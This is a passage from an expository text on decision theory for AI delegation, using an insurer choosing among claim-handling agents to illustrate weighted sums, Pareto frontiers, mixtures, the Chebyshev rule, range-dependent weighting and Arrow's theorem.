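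Treating "almost better" as "better" can also lead a delegator to a worse option. Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example with four options and three permissible rankings, which from best to worst are 3, 2, 1, 4; 2, 1, 4, 3; and 1, 4, 3, 2. Two of the three rankings place option 2 above option 1, two place 3 above 2, and two place 4 above 3, yet all three place 1 above 4. A delegator that started with option 1 and switched to the next option whenever most rankings placed it higher would move to 2, then 3, then 4, and end up worse off. The same problem can arise with majorities as large as one likes if the list of options is longer.

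### Maximality and E-admissibility

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing the best option from choosing a maximal one, meaning that no other option is better (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A delegator can have several maximal options without having a best one. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, E-admissibility, for choices under uncertain probabilities. Applied to weights, it accepts an option only if at least one permissible set of weights makes that option the best.

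Both tests leave the insurer with B, C and E. They differ on a sixth agent that settles 78% of claims for $6 and reads 1,000 files, so that its score is 72 − μ. It beats C only if μ is above 12, B only if μ is below 10, and E only if μ is below 11. No single rival beats it throughout the range, so it is maximal. But it cannot beat both B and C at the same value of μ, so it is never the best and Levi's test rules it out.

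If the insurer believes that one of the permissible weights is correct but doesn't know which, Levi's test seems right, because none of those weights would recommend the sixth agent. But an insurer that wants to limit how far its choice could fall short has a reason to keep that agent. The sixth agent's score is never more than 9 points below the best score at the same weight, while B can fall 11 points short, E 13 and C 17. Sen's test keeps this compromise on the list, so it seems the safer way to draw up a shortlist, with Levi's as a possible second step.

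The breadth of the range of permissible weights determines how many candidates either test can exclude. With a single permissible set of weights, the unanimity rule becomes the ordinary weighted sum and ranks every pair. If all positive weights are permissible, one candidate is better than another only if it dominates it, because any objective on which the other does better could receive nearly all the weight. The maximal candidates are then the frontier, and the E-admissible ones are those that some positive weighted sum would select. The fourth view therefore lies between using one fixed score and keeping the full frontier.

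The exact ends of the range, like the exact limit on records, often don't matter, even though they can look arbitrary. Any range that starts below 11.1 and ends above 15 leaves the same three agents. The weights the insurer treats as settled may matter more. If a point of success could also be worth $2 per claim, D would return to the list, because with μ at 5 it would score 78 to C's 77.

### What to do with the remaining agents

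The simplest response is to pick one of the three. Raz and Sen would allow this, since no remaining agent is worse than another. Chang accepts a coin toss when options are incomparable, when it is indeterminate which is better, or when the delegator doesn't know. She rejects it for options that are on a par, at least as a response to how they compare. Her objection doesn't cover outside reasons for tossing a coin, such as saving time, so it leaves some room for the fast decisions Wang describes. A delegator that picks afresh each time should keep a record of its choices, because a series of permissible picks can leave it worse off than when it started.

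Chang would have the insurer make a commitment instead. It could decide to be a company that doesn't open client files to software, which would give it a reason to choose E now and similar agents later. In terms of the weights, this means adopting a μ above 15. The commitment doesn't show that E was already better, so an insurer that commits to higher accuracy and chooses C has made no mistake.

The insurer doesn't need to settle on an exact weight. It only has to decide whether keeping one more file closed is worth less than about 1.1 cents per claim, more than 1.5 cents, or something in between. Even a partial answer helps, because if the insurer concludes that μ must be at least 12, B becomes better than C, and only B and E remain.

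An AI system that delegates on the insurer's behalf can also leave the decision with a person. It would report the three remaining agents, B, C and E, and the two thresholds, so that the manager can see which judgement is still needed. For routine claims, the manager could decide once for a whole class, and the system would apply that decision until someone revised it. Where there is no time to ask, the insurer can authorise a default in advance. B is the most cautious default of the three, because it falls at most 11 points short of the best agent at any permissible weight.

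## Which agents a weighted sum can never select

When only success and cost count, agent B is on the insurer's frontier, yet no weighted sum selects it. B scores higher than A only if λ, the points of success the insurer would give up to save $1, is below 2.67. It scores higher than C only if λ is above 11, so no value of λ makes B the top scorer. Critics of the single weighted score see this as a serious flaw, because an insurer with a cap of $5 per claim wants B. Supporters answer that an insurer that can divide its claims among several agents has no good reason to want B.

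### Supported and unsupported candidates

On a chart with cost along the bottom and success up the side, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line that rises λ points per dollar. The insurer chooses the agent on the highest of these lines. Changing λ changes their slope, so the chosen agent may be A, C or D. It is never B, because B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through 78% at a cost of $4, ten points above B.

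A frontier candidate is supported if some set of non-negative weights gives it the best weighted sum, and unsupported if none does. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that weighted sums find exactly the frontier candidates on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every candidate. With two objectives, this boundary is the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points on the chart.

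The insurer can also check this by comparing rates. Moving from A to B gains 2.67 points per extra dollar, and moving from B to C gains 11. Anyone with a fixed exchange rate who accepts the first step will also accept the second, so nobody with such a rate stops at B. The rate falls after C, the knee of the frontier, so C is supported. Unsupported candidates appear where extra spending brings increasing returns, which could happen when a slightly better model still fails at the hard step of a task and a much better one completes it.

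Whether a candidate is supported depends on the list of objectives. When the insurer also counts client records, B and the other four agents each win at some weights. An extra objective can't make a supported candidate unsupported, because the delegator can give it a weight of zero. Kalavadia and colleagues take adding objectives to an extreme in a proof about robot routes, where they give every stretch of road its own artificial objective and every possible route becomes supported. But even with three objectives, an agent on the frontier can be unsupported. The sixth agent from the discussion of permissible weights, which settles 78% of claims for $6 and reads 1,000 files, is on the frontier and loses at every set of weights.

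### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced choices

Developers often explore a frontier by trying a series of weights and seeing which agent each one selects. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives for Pareto set generation in multicriteria optimization problems* (1997), Indraneel Das and John Dennis explained why this can mislead. Even if every point on the frontier is supported, evenly spaced weights generally give unevenly spaced points. The weights set only the slope of the sliding line, and where that line touches the frontier also depends on the frontier's shape. Many slopes touch a sharp bend at nearly the same point, while on an almost straight stretch a small change of slope moves the choice a long way.

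*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) shows both problems on two smooth curves. Each design has two criteria that run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and Frommann tried 99 evenly spaced weights from 0.01 to 0.99. The first frontier curves towards the ideal, so all of it is supported, but by Frommann's formula for the curve, 52 of the 99 weights select one of its two ends. The second frontier curves away from the ideal, and the weighted sum selects only its ends. With equal weights, the even compromise on that curve scores 0.56 because it is at 0.56 on both criteria. Either end has a better score of 0.50, although it is as bad as possible on one criterion.

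Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, offer a remedy for the spacing. They compare the weight to a dial that moves the selected point along the frontier at an uneven speed. For two objectives, they define

Φ(w) = (distance along the frontier covered between weight 0 and weight w) / (length of the whole frontier).

To get evenly spaced points, the developer chooses the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Since Φ is usually unknown, SURF solves the problem for a few weights, estimates the distances from the results, adjusts the weights and repeats. On Frommann's first curve, equal spacing would put every weight between about 0.25 and 0.73. In tests that included simulated control tasks and the training of language models on competing goals, SURF covered the frontier more evenly than the methods Jiang and colleagues compared it with.

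The proof that every frontier point has a weight that selects it assumes a form of convexity. If a point has no such weight, a weighted sum can't select it, however the weights are spaced. An insurer with five finished agents can also calculate exactly the weights at which the selected agent changes. Spacing matters more to a developer who must train or test a new agent for each weight.

### Splitting the work

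Suppose the insurer sends 40% of its claims to A and 60% to C. The average cost is 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $6 = $4, and the success rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78%. B costs the same but settles only 68% of claims correctly. If the insurer needs only 68%, it can send about 27% of its claims to C and the rest to A, at an average cost of about $2.33. Once such mixtures count as candidates, B is dominated and is no longer on the frontier, so the insurer loses nothing when the weighted sum excludes it.

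The argument is general. If a delegator can mix candidates in any proportion and cares only about averages, the attainable results form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable. Every frontier point of a convex set is supported, for the following reasons:

1. Take a frontier point x and consider all imaginable results that are better than x on every objective. None of them is attainable.
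2. These better results also form a convex set. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a flat boundary between them, which is a straight line when there are two objectives.
3. The slope of the boundary gives the weights. None of them is negative, because the better results extend without limit in the direction of improvement on every objective. The point x lies on the boundary, so no attainable result has a higher weighted sum.

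In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove a version of this result for decisions that affect what happens next, as when the agent an insurer uses today changes tomorrow's backlog. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a system that settles into the same recurring set of situations under any fixed policy. The attainable long-run averages then form a convex shape with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that involve no chance, and each corner on the frontier is optimal for some set of positive weights. Mixing the policies at two neighbouring corners gives the edge between them and requires a random choice in only one situation.

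The right odds for that random choice are not obvious. For the first policy to count for a share b of the long-run average, the delegator must follow it with probability

α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in the situation where they differ. If the first spends 20% of its time there and the second 10%, equal shares require the delegator to follow the first policy two-thirds of the time.

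Another problem with weighted sums is that a mixture of agents can tie for the best score but never win outright. At λ = 6, A, C and every mixture of the two score 54. At any λ slightly higher or lower, one agent gets all the claims. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove more generally that for almost every set of positive weights, all the best options have identical values on every objective. With two objectives, the exceptions are few enough to number in a list. The insurer has two, at λ = 6 and λ = 0.67.

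An average budget of $4 selects the 40:60 mixture. In a convex set, any optimum under a limit on averages is also optimal for some weighted sum, whose exchange rate is the limit's shadow price, here 6 points per dollar. The budget is the better instruction because it also determines the proportions of the mixture. Mixing also makes success change less abruptly as the limit changes. An average budget of $5 already gives 84% success, so raising it to $6 adds only six points, instead of 22 without mixing.

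### Splitting by difficulty

A random split is the crudest kind of mixture. In *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) study pairs of language models in which the cheap one always answers first and the query goes on to the expensive one only if the cheap one's confidence is below a threshold. They minimise expected cost subject to a limit on expected error. Since a higher threshold sends on more queries and so never costs less, the best threshold is the lowest one that meets the error limit. For text classification, they allow a different threshold for each category.

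They tested the method on two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, with one billion and four billion parameters, and compared it with tossing a coin for each query. The savings are relative to sending everything to the larger model:

| Task | Small model | Large model | Coin toss | Confidence thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 84% | 90% | 87%, saving 48% | 90%, saving 82% |
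| Sorting news by topic | 56% | 78% | 68%, saving 47% | 78%, saving 16% |
| Detecting fake news | 52% | 90% | 72%, saving 46% | 88%, saving 46% |

The coin toss is about midway between the two models in accuracy and cost, as the theory of mixtures predicts. Thresholds do better than any point on the straight line between the models. On fake news, they are 16 points more accurate than the coin toss at almost the same cost.

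The insurer could do something similar by running A on every claim for $1 and passing the half with the lowest confidence to C for another $6, an average of $4 per claim. Suppose A is right on 85% of the high-confidence claims and 35% of the others, which keeps its average at 60%. If C still gets 90% of the low-confidence half right, the insurer settles 87.5% of all claims correctly, compared with 78% for the random split and 68% for B. This estimate is optimistic because claims that are hard for A may also be hard for C. Charalampakos and colleagues make the same simplification in their theory by treating the two models' errors as independent.

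### When splitting is no answer

This assumes that the insurer cares about averages and has enough claims to divide among agents. If no single claim may cost more than $5, the insurer cannot use C, regardless of its effect on the average. The insurer can then mix only A, B and E, and B has the highest success rate of the three.

A job that can't be divided raises a similar problem. For one large claim, the insurer could draw lots between A and C, with a 78% chance of success and an expected cost of $4. But it will pay either $1 or $6, and it may not have $6. Fixed costs can also make it hard to divide work between agents. If connecting each agent to the insurer's systems costs $20,000, using both A and C adds $20,000 to the cost of using one agent. The mixture that matches B's success rate saves $1.67 per claim, so it needs more than 12,000 claims to pay for the second connection.

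Some delegators also have a duty to treat like cases alike. Two clients with identical claims could object if one gets an agent that is right 90% of the time and the other gets one that is right 60% of the time. The insurer can reply that every client had the same 78% chance before the draw, which is better than the 68% that B would give them all. Whether that reply is good enough depends on the law and on what the insurer has promised. Handing over the claims that A is unsure of is easier to defend, because the insurer has a reason for treating two claims differently.

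Mixing agents averages their costs but not their access to data. C may need access to 2,000 client files whether it handles 60% of the claims or all of them. The 40:60 mixture would then expose 2,000 files and B only 200, so the mixture would no longer dominate B. The insurer could reduce the exposure by assigning clients to agents in advance and giving C access only to its own clients' files, but it would have to build that separation into its systems.

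### The utility of the average and the average utility

These cases turn on where the delegator applies its utility. If U is the utility and x is the result of a randomly chosen claim's assignment, it can maximise either

U(E[x]), the utility of the average, or E[U(x)], the average utility.

With a weighted sum the two are always equal. With a non-linear utility they can favour different agents. Suppose the insurer's utility is the success rate in points, minus 30 if the cost is above $4:

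| Choice | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| B | 68 | 68 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| 40% A, 60% C | 78 | 60 |

The mixture costs $4 on average, so it avoids the penalty if the insurer applies its utility to the average. If the insurer applies it to each claim, the 60% of claims that go to C all incur the penalty. The mixture's utility is then an average of its members' utilities, so it can never exceed that of the best member. The best choice is therefore a single agent, which may be unsupported, like B.

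Luo and Pappas apply the utility to average outcomes. They prove that if the utility always rises when one objective improves and no other gets worse, the best policy is on the frontier. With K objectives, it is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies. The insurer has two objectives, success and cost, so it would never need to mix more than two agents.

An insurer with an annual budget has reason to use the utility of the average, because a cheap claim in March helps pay for an expensive one in June. If claims can harm clients, it has reason to evaluate each claim separately, since a good result for one client doesn't compensate another. The insurer loses something by using a weighted sum that passes over B only if its values aren't linear and it either can't mix agents or cares about more than averages. If its exchange rate between objectives is constant, it loses nothing, because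 some other agent is always better by the insurer's own values.

### The weighted Chebyshev rule

A delegator that does want access to unsupported candidates can keep its weights and change the formula. The weighted Chebyshev rule, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, looks at how far a candidate falls short of the best available value on each objective. It scores candidate x as

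T(x) = the largest of wᵢ × (bestᵢ − fᵢ(x)) / rangeᵢ over all objectives i,

and the lowest score wins. The range is the difference between the best and worst values, so every shortfall lies between 0 and 1. With weights of 0.26 on success and 0.74 on cost, the insurer gets B:

| Agent | Shortfall on success | Times 0.26 | Shortfall on cost | Times 0.74 | Score (the larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
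| A | 1.00 | 0.260 | 0 | 0 | 0.260 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.199 | 0.27 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.031 | 0.45 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| E | 0.82 | 0.214 | 0.36 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

B wins whenever the weight on success is between about 0.21 and 0.37, so the weights don't need fine tuning. The rule can select any frontier candidate that has some shortfall on every objective if each objective is weighted in inverse proportion to that shortfall. The candidate's weighted shortfalls are then all equal, so a rival could score lower only by being better on every objective, which is impossible because no rival dominates a frontier candidate. If a candidate is the best on one objective, as A and D are, the delegator can measure shortfalls from a point slightly better than the best so that none of them is zero.

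The Chebyshev rule counts only the largest shortfall, so an agent that settles 67.7% of claims for $4 would tie with B, although B dominates it. Kalavadia and colleagues and Frommann both break such ties by adding a very small multiple of the sum to the score. A more serious problem is that the rule's choice depends on the ranges. The agent that moved the knee, with 98% success for $100 per claim, would widen the range of costs so much that C wins at the same weights. A weighted sum with a fixed λ would rank B and C the same way whether or not that agent was included. The Chebyshev rule also drops B if the insurer can mix agents and applies the rule to averages. At the weights in the table, it would choose a mixture of A and C that settles about 74% of claims for $3.30.

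Kalavadia and colleagues calculate how much a weighted sum can lose by this standard. Their application is robots that trade off the length of a route against its distance from obstacles. In their example, the weighted sum never finds a route that passes between the obstacles. A robot crossing a room once can take only one route, so a mixture is no help on that trip. Let S(x) be the sum of a route's n weighted costs and M(x) the largest of them, and let x_S and x_M be the routes that minimise each. Then

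M(x_S) ≤ S(x_S) ≤ S(x_M) ≤ n × M(x_M).

The first step holds because the largest of several non-negative numbers is no more than their sum, and the second because x_S has the lowest sum. The third holds because n numbers add up to at most n times the largest. With two objectives, the largest shortfall of the weighted sum's choice is therefore at most twice that of the Chebyshev rule's choice. In the insurer's case, with the same weights, A has the smallest sum of shortfalls, and its largest shortfall is only 1.29 times B's. On Frommann's second curve with equal weights, the factor is 1.78, which is close to the bound of 2. The bound matters little, however, to a delegator with a constant exchange rate, which doesn't want to minimise its largest shortfall.

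The Chebyshev rule can also be much harder to compute. For routes through a network, finding the lowest weighted sum is quick, but finding the lowest weighted maximum is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Kalavadia and colleagues work around this by repeatedly cutting a stretch out of the route and rebuilding it with a weighted sum under new weights. They keep whichever complete route is best by the Chebyshev rule. This often works because a short stretch can be supported even when the whole route isn't. Their method was 10 to 100 times faster than existing planners for the weighted maximum and found routes of comparable quality. The insurer doesn't have this difficulty because, with five agents, it only has to calculate five numbers.

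### Evidence from agents

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses the Chebyshev rule to improve coding agents. A language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's harness, which is everything around the underlying model, such as prompts, tools, control logic and checks. The two objectives are for the agent's code to pass its tests and to withstand known attacks. For each of several sets of weights, the system keeps the harness with the best Chebyshev score so far. The system outperformed strong rival methods by more than 10% on two benchmarks.

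That result is weak evidence that unsupported candidates matter. Yu and colleagues report that better harnesses often improved function and security together, which left few trade-offs for a weighted sum to miss. They think the rule helped mainly by keeping the search focused on whichever objective had the largest weighted shortfall. They attribute the lead over simpler methods to this search combined with other features of the design, not to the scoring rule alone.

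Their main measure of success is the share of tasks on which the code both works and is secure. This is an average utility, since each task counts as 1 if the code passes on both objectives and 0 otherwise. The search uses the average for each objective separately, and these two averages don't determine the share that passes on both. If 70% of the code works and 60% is secure, that share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

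Unsupported candidates need not be rare. If 10,000 candidates were scattered evenly over the chart, with two independent objectives, about ten would be expected on the frontier. About seven of those would be supported and the other three or so unsupported. This follows from a formula for random points that Alfréd Rényi and Rolf Sulanke proved in 1963. Real agents are not scattered at random, so measured frontiers are a better guide.

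Sabbatella (2025), in *MALBO*, a master's thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, published a frontier small enough to check by hand. The task was to choose among ten language models for each of three roles in a research team: a manager, a search agent and a writer of the final answer. That allows 1,000 teams, and Sabbatella tested 30 configurations on ten questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Three teams were on the frontier:

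| Team | Questions answered correctly | Cost of all ten questions | Best choice if a correct answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 5 | $0.446 | more than 30 cents |
| Middle | 4 | $0.144 | 2.9 to 30 cents |
| Cheapest | 0 | $0.030 | less than 2.9 cents |

The last column, calculated from the published costs, shows that the middle team is supported. It answered four questions correctly, while a random split between the other two teams at the same average cost would answer only 1.4 correctly. Ten questions are too few to measure accuracy well, but with the other two scores unchanged, the middle team's score would have to fall from four to one for it to become unsupported. Some of the roughly 970 untested teams could be unsupported, and a better team among them could make the middle one unsupported.

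## Where the weights come from

The choice of formula matters little to a delegator that doesn't know its weights. The insurer might work out λ from its accounts, but few delegators have such a figure for every objective, and many would rather start with equal weights. To weight success rates and dollars equally, they must first put both on a common scale, and the choice of scale alone can determine which agent wins.

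### How an agent nobody hires changes the choice

A common method adds up the same scaled shortfalls that the Chebyshev rule compares, and the agent with the smallest total wins. C is four points below the best success rate, out of a range of 34, and costs $5 more than the cheapest agent, out of a range of $11, so its total is

4/34 + 5/11 = 0.12 + 0.45 = 0.57.

D has the best success rate and the highest cost, so its total is 0 + 1 = 1.00, and C wins. Now suppose a provider offers agent F, which settles 95% of claims for $100 each. The ranges grow to 35 points and $99, and the totals become

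C: 5/35 + 5/99 = 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19
D: 1/35 + 11/99 = 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14

| Agent | Total shortfall without F | Total shortfall with F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| E | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| F | – | 1.00 |

D now wins, although F ties for last place. Decision analysts call this rank reversal. Equal weights treat the two ranges as equally valuable, so the ends of the ranges set the exchange rate between success and cost, as they do for the knee of a frontier. Without F, 34 points of success count for as much as $11, or 32 cents a point. With F, 35 points count for as much as $99, or $2.83 a point. D costs $1.50 more than C for each extra point of success, so it ranks below C at the first rate and above C at the second.

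If the delegator gives objective i a weight wᵢ and divides it by a range rᵢ, one unit of objective 1 is worth

(w₁/r₁) / (w₂/r₂)

units of objective 2. A weight of 50% on cost therefore says nothing about the delegator's preferences until someone states the range. To keep its original exchange rate after F appears, the insurer would have to raise the weight on cost from 50% to about 90%. The equal weights in the developer-agent study likewise implied different exchange rates for different tasks and machines.

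People seem to make a similar mistake without any formula. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* describes a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of better and worse versions of several products. Price increases that widened the price range led to more purchases. Adding an option that should have been irrelevant raised the amount participants were willing to pay by around 17% on average.

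### Swing weighting

Asking which objective is most important doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on how much the candidates differ. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (updated in 2024), gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety may matter greatly to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice. The guidance recommends swing weighting, which asks about the improvement from the worst value to the best. For the insurer, the method goes as follows:

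1. It writes down the worst and best values among the agents: 60% and 94% success, $12 and $1 per claim, and 2,000 and no client files.
2. It imagines an agent with the worst value on all three.
3. It decides which single improvement, from worst to best, it would want most. Suppose this is success, which then gets a weight of 100.
4. It compares the other improvements with this one. If cutting the cost from $12 to $1 is worth a third as much, cost gets 33. If closing all 2,000 files is worth 70% as much, records get 70.
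5. It scales each agent's values from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), multiplies them by the weights and adds the results.

B wins with 111, ahead of E with 109 and C with 106. The insurer can check its answers by converting them back into prices. Here the answers imply that a point of success is worth about $1 per claim and a closed file about 1.2 cents. If the insurer adds F to the list, it has to answer again, because the improvement in cost becomes $99. At $1 a point, cost would get the weight of 100 and success only about 35.

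### How people answer

Swing weighting works only if people change their weights when the ranges change, and experiments suggest that they change them too little. In an early study, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, then changed the alternatives, but the weights hardly changed. The students seemed to have their own plausible ranges in mind, which the new alternatives didn't alter.

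Later researchers measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 when people ignore the range and 1 when they allow for it fully. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found values between 0.17 and 0.75, with an average of 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that the index depends on how people are questioned. Two experiments compared direct ratings of importance, swing weights and trade-off questions, which ask how much of one objective a person would give up for another. The index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. An insurer that has just added F would have to raise its weight on cost above 65% to choose C again. If it moved the weight only a third of the way from 50% to 90%,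 it would still pick D.

These index values come from a review in Monat (2009), *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, which proposes a different remedy. Monat would fix the ends of each scale at values the delegator considers terrible and excellent, whether or not any candidate has them. People could then keep giving their usual importance weights, and a new candidate would not change the scale.

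Monat tested this on 42 students and staff, who chose among three cars priced within $200 of each other. The Accord was the most expensive but the best on everything else. With fixed scales and importance weights, all 42 people's answers put the Accord first and the Saturn ahead of the Cavalier. With swing weights and scales based on the three cars, one person's answers no longer put the Accord first, and six people's put the Cavalier ahead of the Saturn. Monat counts these as errors, but the Cavalier was $100 cheaper than the Saturn and only slightly worse, so a few people may really have preferred it. He had also designed the test around small price differences, where he expected the usual scales to do badly. Participants' ideas of a terrible price ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same weight on price meant very different things for different people. A fixed scale prevents rank reversal,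 but someone still has to justify the values chosen for its best and worst points.

Weights also depend on how finely a delegator divides its objectives. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives with more attributes received significantly more total weight under several methods of questioning. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) explain this with a model in which people start from equal weights and adjust them too little.

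Splitting one objective into two can change which agent the insurer chooses. With equal weights on success, cost and records, each scaled to the five agents in the insurer's table, A has the smallest total shortfall (1.10). If the insurer splits success into "right decision" and "right amount", gives all four objectives equal weight, and each agent's success score applies to both parts, C has the smallest shortfall (1.69), followed by B (1.90) and A (2.10).

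In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warned that group averages don't prove that individuals have this bias, because averages across many people tend towards equal weights anyway. But in a later experiment for her dissertation, *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) found that individuals' weights changed too. She also compared five methods of questioning that should have given the same weights, but they gave different ones. People favoured certain numbers, and she concluded that their answers reflected little more than the order of their preferences. Learning how the method works reduced the biases.

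Evidence from real decisions is more mixed. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 environmental and energy cases. How the objectives were structured seemed to affect the weights, especially when some main objectives had more sub-objectives than others, but they found no general tendency towards equal weights.

### Dawes's defence of equal weights

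If people's weights are this unreliable, a delegator might do better not to ask for any. The psychologist Robyn Dawes is the best-known defender of equal weights. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) presented evidence that simple sums predict outcomes such as students' grades better than experts' intuition, even when nobody has calculated the best weights. One of his examples subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples.

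*Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary that equal weights are likely to predict new cases about as well as weights fitted to old ones. This requires each measure to have some validity as a predictor, and all the measures to be on comparable scales, such as ranks or distances from the average. Equal weights avoid picking up accidents of the sample, as fitted weights do, because they aren't estimated from data.

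It also helps if the measures tend to rise and fall together, because different weights then give similar results. Take two measures with the same spread and a correlation of r. The correlation between their equally weighted sum and a sum with weights w and 1 − w is

√((1 + r)/2) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r).

If two standardized objectives have a correlation r of 0.5, a score that weights them 75% and 25% has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted score, so the choice of weights hardly matters. If r is −0.9, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.42. Frontier agents are much closer to the second case, because any gain on one of two objectives brings a loss on the other. Among A, B, C and D, the correlation between success and low cost is −0.89. The insurer's choice of weights therefore matters more once it has filtered out the dominated candidates.

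Dawes's best evidence also concerns predictions, which can be checked against outcomes. An insurer predicting how well an agent will settle claims could sensibly average the agent's results on several relevant tests. But no outcome will show how many dollars a point of success should be worth. Dawes did discuss equal weights for a choice that involved values, which was what bullets the Denver police should use. Equal weights in that case are a judgement about what matters, and the success of simple predictions doesn't make that judgement correct.

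### When there are only rankings

Suppose Pöyhönen is right that people's numbers contain little more than an order. The insurer could then try to combine the rankings directly, as an election combines the rankings of voters. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has a price. His theorem is about voters, but the mathematics is the same if each objective ranks the agents. With at least three agents and a finite number of objectives, no rule based on the rankings alone can meet all of these conditions:

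- it works for every possible combination of rankings;
- its result is complete and transitive;
- if every objective ranks x above y, so does the rule (unanimity);
- the order of x and y depends only on how the objectives rank those two (independence);
- no single objective prevails in every case, whatever the rankings on the others (no dictator).

Giving up any one of them makes a rule possible:

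| Condition given up | What the insurer could use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of rankings | A majority of an odd number of objectives, if the agents form a line and each objective ranks them lower the farther they are from its favourite on either side | The agents may not fit this pattern |
| Completeness | Dominance | It leaves A, B, C and D unranked on success and cost |
| Transitivity | A majority of objectives | The result can go in circles |
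| Unanimity | A fixed list, such as alphabetical order | It ignores the objectives |
| Independence | Points for each rank | Other agents can change the result |
| No dictator | A priority order | Success first means D, at almost any price |

Majority comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose agent G settles 75% of claims for $8 and reads 100 files. G is better than B on success and records, B is better than E on success and cost, and E is better than G on cost and records. Whichever of the three the insurer picks, another is better on two of the three objectives.

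Awarding points by rank avoids circles but allows rank reversal again. Each agent gets a point for every rival it beats on success and another for every rival it beats on cost. B gets five points, A, C and D get four each, and E gets three, so B wins. If the insurer first removes E, which B dominates on these objectives, the other four agents tie with three points each. The range-based scores broke the same condition when F was added.

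A dictator may be acceptable among objectives, though it is objectionable among voters, because ignoring an objective such as cost does not in itself wrong anyone. A hospital, for example, could reasonably let safety prevail in every case. The insurer will want to use the same rule next year, when there will be different agents, which weakens the objection that it has only one set of rankings to combine, not every possible set.

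The theorem doesn't rule out a weighted sum, which uses more than rankings. If the insurer fixes the value of a point in dollars, the order of C and D depends only on those two agents, and F can't change it. The insurer has to set that value itself, even if it measures each objective precisely. The economist Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility remains if a rule can use the size of the gaps on each scale but can't compare gaps on different scales.

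When the delegator is a group, its members have to agree on weights. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the members and the group all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it fails when the members' beliefs differ. Suppose C would save the insurer $20,000 a year. One director thinks there is a 10% chance of a leak that would cost $100,000, and another thinks there is a 1% chance of one that would cost $1 million. Each expects to lose $10,000, so both want C. If the company averages their probabilities (5.5%) and their losses ($550,000), it expects to lose about $30,000 and rejects C. Later theorems show that if members differ in both beliefs and values, a group that maximises expected utility generally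 can't respect all their unanimous preferences unless it follows one member. The directors would do better to test C to settle the chance of a leak before they argue about weights.

### AI delegators without stated weights

An AI system that delegates may be told to keep costs low without being told how to weigh cost against quality. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 11 language models from seven companies as delegators. Each model worked on general research questions (GAIA), customer service conversations (τ-bench) and software function calls (BFCL), and could pass parts of a task to any of the other ten. In the basic instructions, the researchers told the models that cost and speed matter but gave no figure for the value of a correct answer. When the models had information about their peers, the researchers added, "Do not delegate when the marginal quality gain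 is below the marginal cost." A model can't apply that rule without an exchange rate between quality and dollars.

Gao and colleagues ran 23,375 tasks under five conditions. In one, the delegator knew only the names of its peers. In three others, it had descriptions of their strengths and weaknesses in its instructions and could also look up full profiles. In the last, it had no descriptions at the start but could look up profiles when it wanted them. These are the averages for names only and for profiles on request:

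| Benchmark | Quality, names only | Quality, profiles on request | Cost per task, names only | Cost per task, profiles on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 40.8% | $0.211 | $0.199 |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 69.4% | $0.155 | $0.152 |
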